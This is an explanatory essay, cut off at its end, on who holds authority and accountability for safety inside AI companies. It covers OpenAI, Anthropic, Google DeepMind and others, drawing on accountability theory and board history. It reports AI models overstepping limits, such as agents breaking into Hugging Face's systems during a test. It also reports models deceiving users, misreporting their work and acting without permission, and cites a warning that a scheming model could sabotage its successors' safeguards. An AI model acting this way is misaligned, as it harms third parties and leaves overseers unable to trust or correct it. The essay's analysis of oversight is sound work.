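# Who is responsible for ethics and safety inside AI companies, and how they are held to account

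## What does it mean to be responsible for ethics and safety in an AI company?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies develop the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models write software, answer medical questions and increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They can also do harm, and the companies employ people to find out how and to prevent it. Executives, committees and boards are responsible for overseeing that work. Each company has designed these arrangements largely for itself, and they differ a good deal in who has the authority to make which decisions.

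An employee can be responsible for making a model safe without anyone being held accountable when it turns out to be unsafe. Most of the concepts that help distinguish these two kinds of responsibility are older than the AI industry and come from the study of governments, banks and software.

### Ethics work and safety work

An AI company's ethics staff work on fairness, rights, acceptable uses and effects on society. Its safety staff test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and build protections against them.

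Software that screens job applicants is a typical subject of ethics work and the worked example in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023). Someone checking such a product first has to get the parties to agree on a definition of fairness, and then looks for inappropriate bias in the results, such as ranking women below men with the same record. One check is not enough, because developers often retrain these systems after launch.

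A typical piece of safety work is testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. If results come too close to a limit the company set in advance, the safety staff have to add protections, such as filters on what the model will answer or tighter security around its files.

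Academic research has the same division. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts a paper as ethics if it studies harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and as safety if it studies misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. A network analysis of over 6,000 papers, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), found that most connections are within each field and that the links between the two are fragile. The fields also differ in vocabulary. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared, only safety researchers wrote about catastrophic risks, and only ethics researchers wrote about involving affected people in design.

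The line between ethics and safety is partly a convention. *Whose Safety?* classifies papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, so some of the separation follows from that definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects the line and argues that safety research includes all work to prevent harm from AI, whether the harm is bias, surveillance or terrorism. That may well be the better definition, but the line still matters inside a company because the formal rules about holding back a model are almost entirely about safety. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, only those of NVIDIA and Cohere list unlawful discrimination among the risks they cover. If an employee at one of the other ten companies found that a model disadvantaged a group of applicants, that policy would contain no threshold for them to cite.

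### From principles to frameworks

The ethics side came first. From the late 2010s, as AI spread into ordinary products, companies published statements of principle, which usually covered topics such as transparency, fairness and safety. They hired staff to put the principles into practice, and a few also tried outside ethics boards. The principles were voluntary, and Ema and colleagues report that some people in the field concluded that such promises did not deal with the risks well enough and called for independent audits. A promise of fairness also did not specify who in the company had to apply it, to which product and by when.

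In 2023 AI companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks alongside their principles. A framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. METR introduced the idea, and the first framework appeared that September. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that six companies then set out their safety policies for the first AI Safety Summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, they commit to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep a risk below its threshold. They also undertake to build internal accountability, including by "assigning roles,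 responsibilities and sufficient resources". By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

### What accountability requires

The Seoul text puts its sentence about roles under a heading that describes the companies as "accountable", but the text names no body that could question or penalise a company that fell short.

The word has two uses. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can hold an actor to account. A company can claim the virtue for itself. The mechanism takes at least two parties. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which he wrote about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor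 and what he calls a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation of his or her actions and reasons for them. The forum can put questions and reach a verdict, and that verdict can cost the actor something. Bovens breaks this down into seven elements, which fold into a test of five parts for any arrangement in a company:

1. There is an identifiable actor, a person or body whose conduct is at issue.
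2. There is a forum, some particular person or body to which the actor gives the account.
3. The actor has a duty to explain and justify the conduct, and is not free to stay silent.
4. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
5. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about the fifth part. Some think reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely providing information. He counts fines as consequences, along with calls to resign, ruined reputations, and vetoes with which the forum blocks a decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman can usually only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

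A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, is not enough by itself to make the developer accountable. The actor is clear, and the card may explain a good deal, but it is addressed to the public, and a reader who finds it thin has no right to an answer. Bovens regards such openness as a precondition of accountability, because it gives forums information they can use, but as insufficient in itself. By contrast, all five parts of accountability are present when a head of safety must justify her advice on a launch to a board committee that can question her and have her replaced, even if nobody outside the company ever hears of the meeting.

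Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at what someone did, from control, which is broader and includes the orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct in advance. A decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a training run, an internal use or a release, is an instrument of control. A company might give its head of safety a veto but never ask how she used it, or hold its chief executive to account for launches that nobody else had the power to stop. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call for both control and accountability, with people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and who answer for failing to do so. They propose a written record of every consequential decision, each with a named owner. They concede that such a record alone provides only answerability, which becomes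 accountability when the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

The industry's voluntary commitments do badly by this standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no forum to which the laboratories must justify their safety decisions. Its example is OpenAI, which in 2024 dissolved its "superalignment" team, a group working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism was triggered. The finding is hard to dispute for promises that the companies made to the public and then assessed themselves. It is too broad if it extends beyond those promises, since a company's own board can act as a forum, and California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

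### The problem of many hands

A forum with every power it needs may still be unable to identify the actor. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extended it to machine learning. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and the result also depends on hardware and other companies' programs. Machine learning adds a chain of stages, from choosing data to monitoring after release, each with its own staff and often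 with ready-made components from elsewhere. When harm occurs, the fault may lie in any stage or in a combination of them.

At a hypothetical AI company, ten teams share the work of launching a model. Separate teams gather the data, train the model, tune its behaviour, test for biological risks, test hacking skills, look for bias, build filters against dangerous requests and guard the model's files. Lawyers check the system card, and a product team connects the model to a search tool and puts it on sale. The biology team reports that the model is below the company's limit. Two weeks after the launch, a user obtains instructions that the filters should have blocked. The biology team had tested the version before the last round of tuning, the filter team had relied on the biology team's report, and nobody had tested the model together with the search tool, which belonged to the product team.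 Every team can show that it did its job, but nobody at the launch meeting was responsible for judging whether the ten favourable reports together showed that the product was safe.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the company liable as a whole, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible. It can hold the person at the top responsible, who then takes the blame for things she may not have known about. It can hold every member of the organisation responsible, though this conflicts with ordinary ideas of guilt because it treats the statistician the same as the director. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which is the fairest approach but is laborious in a company of thousands.

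In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that forums stop trying to hold individuals responsible too early. He rejects the common excuse that "someone else would have done it", because it would excuse each possible culprit in turn and leave no one responsible. Nor does he think ignorance excuses an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the staff had strong incentives to finish fast. He grants that the faults of all the individuals together often look small beside the damage. He would therefore make named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor its structure and either change it or recommend changes. If they neglected that task, a forum would know whom to blame, whoever else contributed to the disaster. In the imagined launch, such a person would be responsible for noticing that the company's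 tests did not cover the product it was about to sell. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson admits that the two conflict, because the best knowledge comes from years in the organisation and from friends there.

People can avoid blame for AI failures in two further ways, both of which Nissenbaum had noticed in ordinary software. Developers can attribute a failure to a "bug" that nobody could have prevented, and people can blame the computer. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made both excuses more plausible. A statistical model normally makes some errors, so any single error can seem inevitable, and describing systems as intelligent encourages people to blame them.

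### Three lines

Banks and many other large firms use the three lines model, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a second group sets limits and monitors the first, and auditors independent of both check the whole system. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, shows how an AI company could adopt it. Research and product managers would form the first line. The second line would support them with expertise but also challenge them, and the third, internal audit, would report to the board. In a large 2015 survey, three quarters of the internal auditors said their organisation followed the model, but in 2022 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories did. He also found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. Its critics say that the second line is often too close to the people it monitors and sees only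 what they choose to show it. They also object that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge, which is the problem of many hands again.

### Where a company can say no

An AI company can hold back a model at four main points:

- Training: it can decline to start a training run, or stop one, if it doubts that it can handle the model that would result.
- Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, often before any public release: it can keep the model from its engineers or limit what the model may touch.
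- Release: it can delay a launch, confine it to selected customers or cancel it.
- A contract with a customer: it can refuse the customer, or forbid particular uses in the agreement.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Release is the most visible of the four points, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make release almost inevitable. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want someone to have the power to stop an agent that is already running, and they consider that power only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

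AI companies' safety frameworks define how to make go/no-go decisions more clearly than who owns the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies and found that rules for go/no-go decisions were the strongest element of their decision-making, with ten companies scoring 50 per cent or more. Risk ownership was poorly defined, and only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out its framework, but did not specify whether that officer owned all the company's AI risks or only gave advice from the second line.

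## Who decides whether a model is trained, used or released?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, staff assess a model and recommend what to do with it, and the chief executive or other senior managers decide. Safety teams supply much of the evidence but seldom make the final decision. The companies' frontier safety frameworks describe these arrangements most precisely for public release and less precisely for training and internal use.

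### OpenAI's route to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

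A model that OpenAI plans to release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run a set of automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
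3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could come about, what protects against it, how well the protections work and what risk remains.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
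6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on releases but does not decide them. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster", and asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or his designee appoints the group's chair, who has the final say within it, and its members, who serve one-year terms. A chief executive who dislikes the SAG's advice can therefore reject it and appoint other advisers within a year.

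The SAG does decide some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. Those decisions about scope can matter as much as its advice on a launch, because the SAG doesn't review models outside the framework.

Outsiders know little about the people involved. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, noted that the framework does not name the SAG's members. A spokesperson said only that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee, had led the group for two months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which gathered the evidence, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework does not specify which team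 writes the two reports, so a reader cannot tell what a reorganisation would change.

The SSC has "visibility into processes", but the framework also does not require management to bring a particular launch to the committee beforehand. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from 2024, gave the committee authority to delay a launch, which it can use only if it hears of the launch in time.

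### What the 2026 documents added

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the older framework for the details of who approves a deployment, and OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still the foundation of its approach, so the decision-making process stayed the same. The new document assigns legal responsibility for complying with the Californian law to one company in the group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for complying with the EU's code of practice to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

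The two frameworks also define danger differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets a much lower threshold, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as categories of risk.

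Those who can propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework include the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI's lawyers run the process. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board see material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the older framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 it determined that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking capabilities. Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

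Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The text describes safeguards only for the High standard. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after rating both Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Being stronger than OpenAI's earlier safeguards does not show that they are good enough for a Critical model, and outsiders have no standard in the 2025 text to check them against.

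### Permission to keep training

Until 2026 OpenAI's rules dealt much less with training than with release. That changed after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

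Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new OpenAI rule that makes people close to the work responsible for stopping it. Automated systems monitor the model's activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol model use tools.

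In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, which developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write. For a training run, the case would have to cover questions such as whether the training rewards bad behaviour, whether the model can get out of its test environment and whether the monitors would notice.

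The guidelines would give individual senior managers more decision-making power than the SAG has. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. The reviewers include the head of a research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Most of them lead research, but the head of safety could stop a run alone. The managers in charge of a run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

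That comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. But a veto is weaker if the chief executive can override it, and under the *Preparedness Framework* he or his designee makes all final decisions. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. According to the DoNews report, the recommendations are already being put into effect and are likely to change.

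thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power would not sit at one level of management. He also doubted that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. His first objection seems right to me as a matter of design, since managers who share a deadline may all have the same reason to approve.

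By November OpenAI had set out two required safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it moves from there to external deployment. The SAG may take part in these reviews, which leaves open who judges the evidence when it does not. The SSC oversees the process.

### Anthropic's two signatures and its pledge to pause

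Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also approved training and deployment decisions, reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy and received reports of non-compliance. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust.

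This gives the safety side more formal authority than OpenAI's SAG has, because the officer decides alongside the chief executive. The board's authority is less clear, because the policy entitled it to be told about a decision but set out no separate procedure for reversing one.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the officer but changed the company's commitments. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

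Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one company does little good if others carry on. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument against the change is that a pledge to stop is useful precisely when the company has much to lose by stopping. The new rule also gives executives more to decide. They already had to establish whether their safeguards were adequate, and now they must also judge how far ahead of competitors the company is, which outsiders have little means of checking.

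OpenAI has a similar clause, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, find that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Both companies' clauses make a safety decision depend partly on what rivals do, though OpenAI's is about how much protection a model needs and Anthropic's is about whether to stop at all.

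Version 3 replaces the firm pledge with a greater reliance on publication. Anthropic sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain what the models can do, how those abilities could lead to harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains overall. Outsiders could learn more from this than from a list of test scores, but it gives them no power over the decision.

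### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind names committees, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic name office-holders. Under version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, the company draws up a response plan and submits it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for review and approval. The framework gives three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

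Google DeepMind has named some of the people who lead its safety councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president, have co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against the company's AI principles.

The framework does not include the councils' full membership, their voting rules or a procedure for settling disagreements between them. It also does not identify the executive who makes the final decision to launch. Because the three councils appear only as examples, joined by "and/or", an outsider cannot tell which of them reviewed a given model. Approving a response plan may also cover less than approving a launch.

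### How the other developers compare

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) both leave the final decision with senior managers. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide after receiving a written recommendation. Meta's framework refers only to "a leadership team". xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) says the company intends to appoint risk owners but sets out no comparable chain of approval. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's count of published frameworks included no Chinese company.

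In the table, "not published" means that the company's framework, in the version named above, does not answer the question.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility into processes" |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not published for single decisions | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company proceeds |
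| Google DeepMind | Not published | Councils approve the response plan; final launch decision not published | Not published | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | "A leadership team" | Not published | Not published |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not published for single decisions; the board has general oversight | Not published |
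| xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Law enforcement, if xAI learns of an imminent threat |
| Zhipu AI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

A company may have a procedure even if its documents don't describe one. Meta's board, for example, could presumably overrule its managers whether or not a safety framework mentions that power. But if the procedure isn't written down, an employee who wants to challenge a decision, or a journalist who wants to know who made it, has nothing to cite.

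### Use inside the company

A company's own staff often use a model for weeks or months before the public can. Many frameworks deal poorly with this period of internal deployment because companies at first worried mostly about outsiders using a model to make a weapon or attack a network, and a model used only inside the company seemed safe from them. Publication is also tied to release. OpenAI, for example, promises to disclose its test results and its reasons for "major deployments".

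This reasoning is weaker for agents, because they can do harm without a malicious user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A company may also give its newest model access to its code and research, where a mistake or sabotage could affect later models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers agents that only staff use if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model has High hacking ability. OpenAI's 2026 legal document is narrower, applying to models that the company has released and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight. Google DeepMind extended its reviews in September 2025 to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

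Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had made a broader proposal earlier that year in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper warned that a model with hidden aims could use its role in research to weaken the safeguards on its successors, and that a few people in a company could gain great power from an AI system that nobody outside knew about.

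Under one proposal, companies would write rules on who may use a model internally, for what purpose and under which safeguards. An internal deployment team with technical expertise would apply the rules and monitor the model's use. An internal deployment oversight board would supervise the team and consider the wider risks. If researchers wanted to let a new model edit the code that trains its successor, for example, the team would check the permissions and monitoring, and the board would consider whether the company should allow this at all.

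The advantage of two bodies is that the people who run the controls do not also judge whether they are sufficient. But if the chief executive appointed all the board's members and could ignore them, the board would have the same weakness as the SAG. Researchers also try out new versions of a model constantly, and a board that had to approve each one would either slow the work badly or begin to approve versions without examining them. The proposal is more workable if the board sets limits in advance and reviews only the cases that exceed them.

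OpenAI's November post adopts part of the idea, since a model now needs a review before staff can deploy it internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a chapter on internal use, but the card came out on launch day, when staff had already been using the models. Apollo began examining OpenAI's practice in November, with a team of six working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

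### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model adheres to what people want from it. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

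The three categories in the *Preparedness Framework* are about what a model is able to do, so neither deception nor disobedience is a threshold. Both count indirectly, as evidence of whether the safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. OpenAI may have used them that way, or it may have applied an ordinary standard of product quality.

The company's own statements fit either account. The Journal described safety concerns researchers had raised in internal testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", but that explanation includes no threshold for release.

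Jain explained the decision, but these public statements don't show who made it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, who could have been Jain or another executive. The statements also don't show whether the SAG gave a recommendation, whether anyone argued for release, or whether the SSC heard about the matter before the press did.

If the SAG advised against release and a reluctant chief executive agreed, the case would be good evidence that safety advice can stop a valuable product. It would be much weaker evidence if the product managers already thought customers would dislike the model, because nobody would have had to give anything up. OpenAI's disclosure rules are little help in finding out which happened, because they cover major deployments and this model was never deployed. Employees are better placed to find out, because they are allowed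 to ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, if there is one.

OpenAI kept the base model, hoping to train later versions from it. Nearly two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, but this time it judged the model fit for release. The card attributes its findings on the capability thresholds to "we".

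## Can a board or trust stop the company's management?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can replace the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto over a launch, but it elects some of the directors who could stop one. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get legal independence from Google and failed. In each case the aim was to give people who don't profit from a decision some power over those who do. OpenAI's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

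### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board, and neither Microsoft nor the other investors could vote a director out.

By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Two of them ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. The bylaws let a majority, in this case four directors, remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November those four removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications"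 with the board, and appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

Nobody needed to show that the board had acted unlawfully in order to reverse the decision. Three groups had something the board needed:

- Investors wanted Altman back and began pressing for his return almost at once. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk.
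- Microsoft offered the staff somewhere to go. On 20 November it hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, so employees could follow them and carry on much the same work.
- The staff threatened to leave. On the same day 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter that called on the board to resign. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, signed it too.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no one in it. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return and that most of the directors who had removed him would leave. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation by a law firm, which concluded in March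 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report of the investigation.

The board had also lacked information. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She said Altman had withheld facts from the directors and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's investigators did not think this required his dismissal. If Toner is right, though, Altman controlled much of what the board knew about him, and its only effective sanction was to dismiss him.

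The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a fight over safety, as people often describe it. Toner's complaints included safety processes, but Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, denied that a disagreement over safety had caused the removal. The episode does show that a legal power has little force when the people subject to it can leave together. The board weakened its position further by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-line accusation, and many also had shares whose value depended on the outcome.

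### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of their intended beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from both offices and kept the nonprofit in control.

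The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Claims Journal (2026) explains that such a company must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, including society and the environment, but that its board decides how to weigh them. A board with that much discretion could give safety a great deal of weight or very little. The attorneys general therefore asked for more specific terms, most of which are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

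1. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It does this through a special class of shares, Class N.
2. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
3. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.
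4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the foundation and can halt the release of a model.
5. The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

The second term is much stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. Suppose a three-month delay would reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack but cost the company $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the reduced risk against the lost sales, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the stockholders' loss.

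They could still take the money into account indirectly. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company's structure as a way of ensuring that its mission and its commercial success "advance together". A director who believes this could argue that the $5 billion would pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. The rule permits both arguments because they are about the mission. It forbids directors from deciding for a particular reason, but outsiders can rarely see their reasons.

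The foundation also keeps control only as long as it chooses to. The terms apply while it holds its Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give up those shares. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could then go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

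Even so, these terms are stronger than a voluntary promise, because either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither can end the agreement alone. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum outside the company that is entitled to some explanations and can seek a sanction. In November 2026 California sued the foundation as well as the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

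### The Safety and Security Committee

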